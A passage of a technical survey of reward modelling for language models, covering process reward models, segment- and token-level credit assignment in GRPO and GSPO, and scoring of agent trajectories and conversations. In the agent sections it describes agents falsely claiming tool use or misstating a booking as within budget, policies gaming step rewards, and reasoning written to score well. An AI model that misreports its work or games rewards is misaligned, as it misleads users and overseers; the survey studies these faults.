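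The purpose matters in practice too. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process models on three kinds of step label. They tested the models on best-of-8 selection across seven benchmarks and on error-finding in ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first faulty step in a solution or judge that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones.

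| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Error-finding (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A 72-billion-parameter language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors and worst for selection, although the selection scores differ by only a point. All three scored below majority voting, which needs no reward model and reached 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 grading, which counts only the final answer. Policies often reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, so a strict process model scores lower when it rejects those solutions. They also found that many existing process models tend to give their lowest step score to the final answer, which suggests that these models had partly become outcome models.

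The human labels' advantage in finding errors came from hard problems. On grade-school problems, rollout labels had the higher F1, 74.0 against 68.2. On olympiad problems, their F1 was 19.4, against 50.7 for human labels, probably because the model that finishes the solutions fails so often there that its failures are weak evidence of whether the step is correct.

Combining sources of labels helps. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, and a process model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Xie and colleagues used a judging model only to detect continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labelled, and counted these as failures. In later rounds of training, they also replaced labels that differed strongly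 from the process model's predictions. Error-finding F1 rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 with the first correction and 57.4 with both. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, barely above the 75.8% from majority voting.

### Learning how reliable a step score is

A process model trained on rollouts normally treats K/N as the exact answer, and it returns a single number that doesn't distinguish a firm estimate from a guess. The method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, from May 2026, makes the model return two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the predicted success rate. The second, κ, is the concentration, which measures how sure the model is of μ. Together they define a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with standard deviation

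σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

With μ at 0.5, a κ of 2 gives a σ of 0.29, and a κ of 24 gives 0.10.

The model trains on the counts and maximises the probability its distribution gives to the observed K. Suppose it predicts a μ of 0.5 for a step with eight continuations. If κ is very large, four successes have a probability of 27% and one success has a probability of 3%. If κ is 2, every count from 0 to 8 has a probability of 11%. Higher confidence, meaning a larger κ, therefore lowers the loss when the count is close to the prediction and raises it when the count is far off. A second loss term penalises high κ in proportion to the gap between μ and K/N.

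The experiments used visual reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, with 16 continuations per step in the training data. Across four base models, the method improved average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard process model, but it detected wrong steps only about as well. The two also select solutions differently. The standard version picks the solution with the highest average score, while the new one subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step, so some of the gain may come from the selection rule.

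Reliability estimates can also save computation. Instead of always generating 16 solutions, the policy generates a few and stops once the top solution's pessimistic score exceeds the optimistic score of every other solution. Otherwise it retries the strongest alternative from a weak or uncertain step. With two base models, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points. Estimating uncertainty from the ordinary score alone was less accurate in every test.

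Reliability here refers to the predicted success rate. If nearly all continuations repair a certain kind of mistake, the counts will be high and consistent, and the model will learn to confidently give that mistake a high score.

### Where step scoring stands in 2026

Process models still usually beat outcome models at choosing among finished solutions in the comparisons that Liu and colleagues collect. With step labels from rollouts, they led by 1.7 to 4.1 points in best-of-256 selection for three policies. Their gain over majority voting is less certain, as the two best-of-8 experiments show. Process models that reason in words before scoring a step do better still. In one comparison on MATH problems, best-of-32 accuracy was about 80% with a scalar model and 87% with a reasoning model built on the same base, though the reasoning model used more compute per score.

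Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, have weakened the case for a separate step scorer. Liu and colleagues cite work in which these models ranked their own solutions better than external process models did, by at least 3.3 points.

Researchers disagree about whether to train policies on step scores. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from outcome rewards alone, and theory suggests that a policy can sometimes learn nearly as much from total rewards as from step rewards. Policies trained on step scores have learned to add correct but unnecessary steps, or to write very few steps. In one recent experiment, training on process rewards alone collapsed. The researchers fixed this by using the final answer to separate right responses from wrong ones, and the process score only to compare right responses with each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weak results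 so far could reflect either a basic limitation or poor implementation.

### Cost, agreement and steps outside mathematics

Labels for parts of a response need not cost more than preferences, because reading takes most of the time in both cases.

| Label | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans of three types (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes per question, the same as preferences among four answers | Low on exact boundaries, reasonably high on whether a sentence or sub-sentence has an error |
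| Liked and disliked spans (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 455 seconds per pair of answers, against 419 for an A/B choice alone | Negligible on exact spans, moderate on the A/B choice |
| Human step labels (Lightman and colleagues) | A reader for each solution, up to its first error | Labellers had to match the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions |
| Rollout labels (Xie and colleagues) | No readers, but eight continuations per step and a known answer | 61% to 67% with human step labels |

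The low agreement on exact spans is weak evidence that annotators disagreed about the faults, because CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask them to mark every one. An annotator could skip a span that another marked and still accept the criticism. The annotators' A/B choices had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model trained on the raw spans would still treat every unmarked fault as acceptable text.

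Outside mathematics, the harder problem is defining a step. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to put each step on its own line, and Zhang and colleagues cut solutions at blank lines. The same rules would divide an essay into paragraphs, but a paragraph can be partly true, badly placed or dull, and the label "correct" doesn't describe any of these well. Stopping at the first error also suits only chains of reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. If the third of ten travel tips is wrong, the seven after it still need labels. Rollouts need a final answer to check, which an essay doesn't have.

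*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists MR-Ben, a benchmark that tests step scoring in seven fields, including medicine, biology and code. In these fields, a step can still be plainly wrong. Liu and colleagues report that process models trained on mathematics work fairly well in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history. Agents' steps have more obvious boundaries, since each turn or tool call can count as a step.

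For open-ended text, developers have to define the units and kinds of error for each task, which Wu and colleagues list among the main limitations of their approach. They use a practical procedure for this, in which annotators first mark errors freely on a sample and then label the smallest units on which they agree.

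## Training experiments that change only the unit of reward

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once, such as the labels, the reward model and how its scores are used to train the policy. A cleaner test keeps the training algorithm, and ideally the scores, fixed and changes only how much text shares an advantage. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, mostly with GRPO, whose advantage formula works for any unit of text.

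### Three ways to put scores into a GRPO update

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, set out the options for calculating GRPO's advantages when all responses divide into the same segments, such as answers to a fixed list of questions. If r_g is the reward of response g and r_g,s is the reward of its segment s, the advantages are

shared: A_g = (r_g − group mean of r) / group standard deviation of r

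per segment: A_g,s = (r_g,s − group mean for segment s) / group standard deviation for segment s

mixed: α · A_g,s + (1 − α) · A_g

Every token receives the advantage of its response, the advantage of its segment, or the weighted mix of the two. Suppose a group has four responses of two segments each, each response's reward is the mean of its segment rewards, and α is 0.5.

| Response | Segment rewards | Response reward | Shared advantage | Segment advantages | Mix |
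|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| B | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 1, 1 | 1.21, 1.21 |
| C | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.41 | −1, −1 | −1.21, −1.21 |
| D | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | −1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |

With a shared advantage, responses A and D have no effect on the policy, although each contains one good segment and one bad one. Segment advantages use this difference between segments. The mix gives it half the weight and still gives extra credit to B, whose segments are all good.

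Kim and colleagues show that the average squared difference between the shared advantage and the segment advantage is 2(1 − κ), where κ is their correlation. If the segments' rewards are independent and equally variable, κ is 1/√S for S segments. The average squared difference is then 0.59 for two segments and 1.24 for seven, so separate advantages should matter more for responses with more segments.

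### What "sequence" means in GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) changes the probability ratio in the update, not the reward. GRPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio: the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The two policies differ because developers usually make several updates from one large batch of responses.

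Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response of |y| tokens:

s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

The weight s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 1, then s is 1.06, and GSPO applies that weight to all three. GSPO also clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With the paper's upper limit of 1.0004, a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage no longer contributes to the update once its total probability has risen by about 49%.

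GSPO still gives each response one score and one advantage, which it calculates with GRPO's formula. The GSPO paper also describes a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the response-level ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) uses this option to combine token-level advantages with GSPO's ratio and clipping. SD-GRPO instead combines segment-level advantages with GRPO's token-level ratios.

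Zheng and colleagues argue that the ratio should cover the same unit as the reward, because ratios for single tokens add noise that builds up over a long response. GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter model more efficiently than GRPO, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also recommends compatible units, and warns that combining a response-level ratio with token-level advantages also creates a mismatch.

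GSPO's advantage may come from clipping whole responses rather than from weighting them by the importance ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping response-level clipping in both, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

### One score per document or one per section

The most direct test on ordinary prose uses long research reports. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) built 1,378 synthetic writing tasks, each with a query and an outline of three to six sections. Their method, SH-PRM (short-horizon process reward method), gives each section its own score and advantage. The paper calls these sections "paragraphs", but they have titles and average about 1,480 tokens, much longer than ordinary paragraphs.

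For each section, the policy receives the query, the outline, the section's title and the text of all earlier sections. It writes eight candidates for that section, and GRPO compares their scores. Because all eight continue the same text, the quality of the other sections cannot affect the comparison. The earlier sections are reference text during training, so the policy never practises continuing from its own mistakes. A section's reward also ignores how the section affects later ones, so rewarding sections separately can be misleading.

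In the document-level baseline, the policy wrote complete documents, and each received a single score for usability, relevance and fluency. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the outputs for both the baseline and SH-PRM, but with different prompts. For SH-PRM, it rated each section from 0 to 5 on adherence to the section title, coherence with the preceding text and relevance to the query, and the three ratings were averaged. The main comparison therefore changes the criteria as well as the unit, but another version gave each section one overall score instead of three ratings.

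The table shows results on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research queries on which responses are graded from 0 to 100. Best-of-8 selection used the rubric to choose among eight responses from the untrained model.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| None, with best-of-8 selection | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One score per document | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
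| One overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Three-part rubric per section | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

SH-PRM raised Qwen3-32B's score from 35.85 to 38.84, while document-level training raised it to only 36.03. Giving each section one overall score accounted for 0.45 points of that 2.81-point lead, and adding the rubric accounted for the other 2.36. For the two smaller models, the change from scoring documents to scoring sections accounted for slightly more than half of the lead.

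The rubric also had an odd effect on Qwen3-32B. When Xu's team removed any one of the rubric's three criteria, the result fell to between 35.03 and 36.36, below the 36.48 achieved with no rubric. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so chance may explain part of these differences.

A further experiment on Qwen3-8B is a fairer test of the reward unit. The policy again wrote section by section and Gemini used the full rubric, but the section scores were summed into one shared advantage. The shared advantage scored 34.16, and separate advantages scored 35.61. On WritingBench, a second benchmark, the shared advantage scored 68.8, separate advantages 70.6, and document-level training 63.7. Keeping the section scores separate therefore added about 1.5 to 2 points.

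Xu and colleagues designed this version as a control for variance, enlarging its group of candidates to reduce noise. Because it still did worse, they conclude that variance alone does not explain the benefit of separate advantages. The control is hard to assess because they report that the enlarged group matched the number of segments per document, but documents had three to six sections and the ordinary group already had eight candidates. Separating the advantages also reduces variance, so the experiment cannot cleanly distinguish the effect of better credit assignment from that of lower noise.

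Scores also varied with the number of segments per document. Qwen3-8B scored 34.26 with two segments, 35.64 with four and 36.95 with six, but only 33.20 with eight and 33.58 with ten. The last two results are about the same as with one score per document. Xu and colleagues suggest that very small segments hurt coherence. But the 3.75-point drop from six to eight segments is larger than SH-PRM's lead over the baseline, so the results are either very sensitive to the number of segments or very noisy.

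### The judge and the budgets

Gemini-2.5-Flash both supplied the training rewards and graded the results. The paper argues that any bias in the judge affects all versions equally. That is true of a fixed bias, but a policy can learn a judge's preferences during training, and SH-PRM gave the policy more detailed information about those preferences than the baseline did.

As a check, a Qwen model regraded the three main versions of Qwen3-8B.

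| Judge | Untrained | One score per document | Rubric per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 29.49 | 33.42 | 35.61 |
| Qwen model | 33.95 | 35.01 | 36.20 |

With the second judge, the order stayed the same, but section scores' lead over document scores fell from 2.19 to 1.19 points. This judge's ratings for completeness, insight, instruction following and readability rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which makes the 1.19-point rise in the overall score hard to explain. Nobody repeated the check for Qwen3-32B, which produced the headline result.

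Three annotators also ranked the outputs of the three versions for all 100 queries. They preferred SH-PRM to document-level training in 56% of comparisons and to the untrained model in 60%. They preferred document-level training to the untrained model in 56%. These rates imply average ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16. The paper reports 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72, which cannot all be right because the average ranks of three systems must add up to 6. If the win rates are correct, the annotators slightly preferred SH-PRM to document-level training, though the standard error of that 56% is between 3 and 5 points, depending on how often they agreed.

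The training budgets were similar but not equal. SH-PRM took 52.8 seconds per step and reached its target in 300 steps, or 4.4 hours. The baseline took 45.2 seconds per step and was still unstable after 450 steps, or more than 5.6 hours. The paper estimates that SH-PRM used 1.16 times as many tokens in total as the baseline, but that estimate includes the sections SH-PRM writes and omits the baseline's documents, which average about 6,400 tokens. The baseline generated more text per step.

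The baseline may also have been poorly tuned, and better settings could narrow the gap. Without a drift penalty, it collapsed after about 80 steps, and with one, it soon stopped improving.

### The same scores, shared or separate

Kim and colleagues isolate the unit of reward more cleanly. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and ran each main experiment with three random seeds. In the first two tasks, both versions of the training used the same segment scores. One version averaged the scores into a single advantage shared by all segments, and the other gave each segment its own advantage.

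The first task was to describe several unrelated photographs in one response. The reward for each description was its similarity to a human-written one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the 2-billion-parameter model, separate advantages raised the average reward from 0.370 to 0.383 for three photographs and from 0.332 to 0.357 for seven. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.015 and 0.028. The larger gains for seven photographs fit the prediction from the formula.

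In the second task, the model answered four questions about a set of charts. When it wrote brief reasoning before each answer, separate advantages improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points. When it answered directly, the effect ranged from −1.7 to +1.9 points and was negative in four of six comparisons. Kim's team attributes the difference to length, since misplaced credit affects more tokens when each segment includes reasoning. The test set had only 272 questions, so the consistent improvement with reasoning is better evidence than the result of any single comparison.

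The third task was to write captions for scientific figures with two to seven panels. These captions depend on each other because the panels belong to one experiment. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, scored by similarity to the published captions.

| Training | Score for the whole set of captions | Average score per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 0.382 |
| One score for the whole set | 0.416 | 0.392 |
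| Caption scores averaged into one | 0.403 | 0.392 |
| Separate caption advantages | 0.412 | 0.404 |
| Equal mix of whole-set and caption advantages | 0.420 | 0.404 |

Averaging the caption scores into one reward gave no better captions than scoring the whole set. Captions improved only when each had its own advantage. The mix kept that improvement and also had the best whole-set score. When GPT-4o compared outputs without seeing the figures, the mix's win rate was 10.5 points higher than that of whole-set scoring and 11.2 points higher than that of separate advantages. Mixing weights (α) from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results in single runs.

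### Checking sentences against a corpus

The next experiment applies the same test to sentences in answers to factual questions. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) wanted sentence rewards that needed little enough compute to be calculated thousands of times. Their method is called CorVer. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and an index counts how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. The reward is −0.2 for no matches, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more.

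These counts are a rough guide to truth. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20. The count doesn't depend on the relation between subject and object, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would probably earn the highest reward. CorVer therefore adds each sentence's reward to response-level rewards for a correct final answer and the right format. It combines the rewards before GRPO calculates advantages, whereas SD-GRPO combines the advantages.

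Fan and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The averages below cover five question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.32 |
| Correctness and format rewards only | 32.55 |
| With corpus rewards, averaged over the response | 35.48 |
| With corpus rewards for each sentence | 37.72 |
| Corpus rewards for each sentence, without the correctness reward | 32.50 |

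The corpus information added 2.93 points, and assigning it to sentences added another 2.24. Sentence-level assignment improved scores on all five benchmarks, with gains from 0.35 points on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, to 5.02 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The last row shows that the sentence rewards depend on the correctness reward. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematical reasoning, where segment rewards did worse alone than when combined with a reward for the final answer.

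The benchmarks measure final answers, not the truth of each sentence. In a separate test, the share of supported claims in the model's reasoning rose from 83.7% before training to 85.0% after CorVer. That test did not include the version with averaged corpus rewards, so it can't show whether sentence-level credit made the sentences more accurate.

### Adding token credit to a response score

Some instructions concern only a few words of a response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a model, called a discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to each requirement in the prompt. A token's reward is its relevance, with a plus sign if the response meets the requirement and a minus sign if it does not. The method normalises these rewards within each response, averages them over the requirements, and adds them to the GRPO advantage:

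token's advantage = response advantage + 0.5 · normalised token reward

Suppose one token in a ten-token response is a forbidden word, and the discriminator marks only that token. The raw rewards are −1 for the forbidden word and 0 for the other nine tokens. Normalisation changes these to −3 and 0.33. If the response advantage is −0.5, the final value is −2 for the forbidden word and −0.33 for each of the other tokens.

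A weight of 0.5 on the normalised token rewards worked best among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These rewards average zero within every response, so they don't indicate which response is better, and a large weight obscures the signal that does. The sweep used three of the four benchmarks in the paper's main results, so those results may slightly overstate how well this setting works. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a similar sum with a default weight of 1, and recommends a smaller weight when the scorer is less reliable.

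Accuracy depended on the quality of the token labels. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy over the four benchmarks was 53.7% before training and 59.4% after training with the response-level reward alone. Adding token rewards from the discriminator raised it to 61.0%. A discriminator trained on simpler labels reached 59.3%, no better than using no token rewards. With random relevance scores, accuracy fell to 52.9%, below the starting model. The discriminator added 8.5% overhead to training.

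*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* finds the tokens that matter for each reward without a discriminator. The method runs the policy over its response with and without the information behind a reward, such as a database error message. Tokens whose predictions change most get more of that reward's advantage, while the total credit for the response stays fixed. Compared with equal credit for every token, this raised average accuracy on writing database queries from 67.32% to 68.60% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.55% to 73.15% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On instruction following, two models gained 1.17 and 0.69 points.

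Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested token rewards on document retrieval in *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval*. They trained a small T5 model to find documents by writing their identifiers. Each token narrows the set of documents the identifier can refer to. Their method, TCA-GRPO, rewards a token when the model's internal state is close to that of a frozen copy at the same position in the correct identifier. Every token in a completely correct identifier gets a bonus, and each token beyond the correct length gets a penalty of 0.5.

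On a web-search dataset, the first result was right for 39.10% of queries with response-level rewards and 39.60% with token rewards. On questions answered by Wikipedia pages, the figures were 48.80% and 50.02%. Zhao and colleagues report significance tests against other retrieval methods but not for these two comparisons. The token reward also contains extra information from the frozen copy, so the gains may not come from the smaller unit alone.

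### How large the gains are and which tasks benefit

Points on different benchmarks are not comparable, so a better measure is how much giving separate credit to parts of a response adds, relative to what reinforcement learning achieves with one advantage per response. The table uses the closest available comparison from each study. The photograph scores are multiplied by 100, and the retrieval models start from supervised training.

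| Task | Before reinforcement learning | One advantage per response | Finer advantages | Extra gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, 8B (Xu and colleagues) | 29.5 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 31 |
| Descriptions of seven photographs, 2B (Kim and colleagues) | 19.2 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 18 |
| Chart questions with reasoning, 4B (Kim and colleagues) | 32.4 | 35.3 | 37.6 | 79 |
| Factual questions, 3B (Fan and colleagues) | 30.3 | 35.5 | 37.7 | 43 |
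| Instruction following, 4B (*Rubrics to Tokens*) | 53.7 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 29 |
| Database queries, 7B (*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*) | 69.3 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70 |
| Web-page retrieval (Zhao and colleagues) | 38.1 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 51 |
| Wikipedia retrieval (Zhao and colleagues) | 42.3 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 19 |

In every row, most of the improvement came from training with one advantage per response. Assigning credit to smaller units added a further gain of about 20% to 80% of that amount. The highest percentages occur where the response-level gain was small, so they reflect small denominators as well as large benefits.

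Tasks gain most reliably when they have several parts that a program or judge can score separately, and each part has enough text for misplaced credit to matter. Short direct answers did not improve consistently. If the parts depend on each other, as the figure captions do, combining separate advantages with one for the whole response is safer than using separate advantages alone. Research reports also have such dependencies, but Xu and colleagues did not test a mix of section and document scores.

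These experiments provide less evidence about learned reward models, because their scores came from prompted judges, reference texts, word counts and automatic checks rather than a segment-level model trained on human preferences. In the PPO experiments with learned segment rewards, rewarding segments also worked better than rewarding whole responses, but only with suitable normalisation. Several of the new experiments also used tasks that came with segment boundaries, such as section titles, numbered photographs or separate questions, which an ordinary chatbot answer lacks.

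## Scoring whole agent trajectories and conversations

An agent's messages and tool calls divide its work into clear steps, but these steps are hard to judge in isolation. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for less than £150 a night, then lowers the limit to £100. The agent searches, books a room for £140, and replies that it has found a well-reviewed hotel near the station, within the user's budget. The reply is clear, polite and relevant, so a response-level model that receives only this reply has no basis for scoring it low. A scorer can detect the error only by comparing the reply with the search result and the user's second message.

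### What the last reply can hide

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for trajectory-level reward models. Its grading rules cover many faults. For example, an agent gets the lowest planning score if it claims to have used a tool it never called, or if it attributes a fact to a tool whose output contradicts it. A fluent final summary can hide either fault.

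An agent can also take an unsafe step before a harmless-looking ending. Under the benchmark's safety rules, an agent that makes real progress towards something harmful and then refuses to continue gets 2 out of 5. A scorer that receives only the final refusal would probably rate it highly. Any tool call that enables wrongdoing gets the lowest score, even if the user never sees the output.

Final-answer scoring can reward a lucky agent, just as it can reward a flawed solution in mathematics. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) found in *Divergent Paths* that agents in a medical benchmark could often name the correct diagnosis from the model's existing knowledge, without using the tools, so they kept only the tasks on which the success rate fell when the tools were removed. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-TRACE* that software tests can be incomplete or give different results from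 one run to the next, so a patch can pass without fixing the problem. Test results also give the same reward to an agent that goes straight to the fault and one that rereads the same files dozens of times. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Checking the final result still has advantages over scoring the steps too strictly. Data-analysis agents often guess a column name, get an error message and correct the guess. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) collected steps with such errors from attempts that ended in the right answer. General-purpose process reward models often gave these steps low scores, although the errors had helped the agents learn what the data file contained.

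### What a trajectory contains

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a trajectory as

τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

where o₀ is the task prompt, each a is a complete output from the policy, such as a tool call or a reply, and each later o is what the policy receives in return, such as search results or an error message. In a conversation, the user's later messages are also observations. Some scorers receive the policy's private reasoning as well. The policy writes only the a's, so training changes the probabilities of those tokens alone, even though a scorer needs the o's to judge them.

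### One number for the whole record

The simplest trajectory-level model is a standard reward model trained on pairs of complete logs instead of pairs of responses. Its score can reflect how the steps fit together, but the training algorithm still has to determine which steps contributed to it.

In Ren and colleagues' method, the predicted reward changes mainly between turns. They examined a search agent's value function on 2,048 trajectories of about eight turns each. Differences between the turns' average values accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in predicted reward within a trajectory. The predictions were fairly stable while the policy wrote a message and often changed sharply between messages.

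The method therefore passes credit back from turn to turn instead of from token to token. In generalized advantage estimation, the weight on a later change in predicted reward is multiplied by λ at every step. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the change comes five turns, or 1,000 tokens, later. It keeps 77% of its weight if each turn is a step, and almost none if each token is. The method then adjusts the advantages of individual tokens while keeping their average equal to the turn's advantage. It does not change how the trajectory is scored.

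A model can also process the whole record but judge only the outcome. Precog-RM, by Gill and colleagues, converts each action and tool output into a vector and predicts success by comparing the attempt with labelled attempts at the same task. On unseen tasks from three benchmarks, it scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 78% to 95% of the time. In GRPO training, Gill and colleagues stopped attempts once the model predicted the result with high confidence, and used that prediction as the reward. This cut computation by up to 47.3%, and the success rate stayed within one standard deviation of that from ordinary training. However, the labels are final outcomes, so the model learns to score a lucky success like any other.

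Precog-RM leaves out the policy's written reasoning because it added no information about the outcome. Another possible reason to leave it out of a reward is that a policy trained on scores for its reasoning could learn to write what scores well instead of what led to its actions.

### A rubric for the finished record

SWE-TRACE, Han and colleagues' software repair system, adds explicit criteria to trajectory scoring. A language model first writes a rubric for each issue. The rubric can name the files or functions that matter, describe the kind of change required, discourage pointless repeated tests, and set a reasonable number of steps. A trained scorer then rates how well the finished trajectory meets each criterion and combines the ratings in a weighted sum, s, between 0 and 1.

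Han and colleagues' scorer is trajectory-level in this report's terms because it returns one score per finished attempt, though they call it a process reward model. It learns through the Bradley-Terry loss from pairs of attempts. Either one attempt passed the tests and the other failed, or both were plausible and a judging model picked one under the rubric.

The reward for the policy combines this score with the test result:

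reward = (1 − γ) · s, if the tests fail

reward = γ + (1 − γ) · s, if the tests pass

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. With γ at 0.7, a well-conducted failure with a score of 0.9 earns 0.27, while a messy success with a score of 0.1 earns 0.73. Every success beats every failure by at least 2γ − 1, which is 0.4 here.

This margin limits the rubric's influence only when a group contains both successes and failures. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, or every attempt passes, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor (1 − γ), so the rubric alone determines the advantages and they are not scaled down. This gives the policy something to learn from on very hard issues, but if the rubric names the wrong file, no test result counteracts the mistake.

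### Step scores combined into a total

A developer can instead score every step and combine the results. DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' scorer for data-analysis agents, targets silent errors, where code runs normally but produces a wrong result. In one example, an agent reports drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, but the zone is missing from the image, which the program saved without an error. DataPRM can run its own code and query other models about images or documents before it scores a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to an error that ruins the solution, and 0.5 to a mistake the agent can still correct, such as a wrong column name.

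For training, Qiu and colleagues use

reward = 0.5 · outcome + 0.5 · mean step score

and replace the last step's score with the outcome if the two disagree. With outcomes of 0 or 1, this replacement puts every success above 0.5 and every failure below it. The gap can be small, though. A 20-step failure with 19 perfect steps earns 0.475, and a 20-step success in which only the last step scores above 0 earns 0.525.

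Averaging also dilutes serious faults. If the hotel agent's search, booking and reply score 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.33. Seven more harmless searches, each scoring 1, would raise it to 0.8 without improving the booking. Plan-RewardBench's safety rules avoid this by scoring a trajectory according to its worst episode.

*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) uses another aggregation function for agents that answer questions about long histories, such as months of conversation. The agent searches the history, decides after each search whether to write a note or skip the results, and eventually stops. A reward model scores every action, given the correct answer and the supporting passages. The method averages the scores within each type of action, puts the types on a common scale, and averages across them.

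For example, suppose six searches average 0.9, the only note scores 0.3 and the decision to stop scores 0.6. A plain mean gives 0.79, while the balanced mean gives 0.6, so extra searches don't dilute the note's low score. However, the formula ignores action types that don't occur, so a policy might raise its reward by avoiding a type of action it does badly, unless the scores for its other actions penalise this.

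### Conversations that differ at several turns

Training a reward model to score whole conversations requires pairs that differ in more than the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that common preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of longer conversations that are identical up to the final turn. A reward model trained on these pairs gets little training in judging the earlier turns.

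MUSIC makes new preference pairs without human labels. It takes a conversation from an existing dataset and cuts it at a random turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes two continuations of up to five turns each, playing both the user and the assistant. In the preferred version, the assistant answers the user normally. In the rejected version, it follows a hidden prompt to invent a related but different question at every turn and answer that instead. Only the answer appears in the conversation. If the user asks how to store basil, the assistant might give good advice on growing it. The simulated user responds to each version separately, so the two conversations diverge.

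Li and colleagues added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They compared it with a model trained on the ordinary pairs alone. In three-turn conversations, each reward model chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations and preferred those selected by the model trained with MUSIC. The MUSIC model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates, although the paper shows the win rates only in a chart. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single responses, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%.

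The conversation test is narrower than the training data might suggest, because all the candidates at a given turn follow the same earlier messages. The reward model only has to choose the next reply and never has to compare two conversations that differ in several places. Every reply the method adds to the rejected conversation in a training pair is off-target on its own, so a model could learn to detect irrelevant answers without learning to check whether a later turn contradicts an earlier one.

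The comparison has other weaknesses. Gemini wrote the added pairs and also judged the results. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the baseline made about 2.2 passes through its smaller dataset, while the MUSIC model made about 1.5 through its own. Li and colleagues themselves recommend fewer than two passes to limit overfitting, so the extra passes may have put the baseline at a disadvantage.

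### How Plan-RewardBench builds its pairs

Plan-RewardBench tests the comparison that MUSIC's evaluation leaves out. Each of its 1,171 items contains a set of tools, a user's requests and two complete trajectories, and the evaluator has to identify the better one. The items cover four kinds of situation:

- planning a task that needs several tool calls
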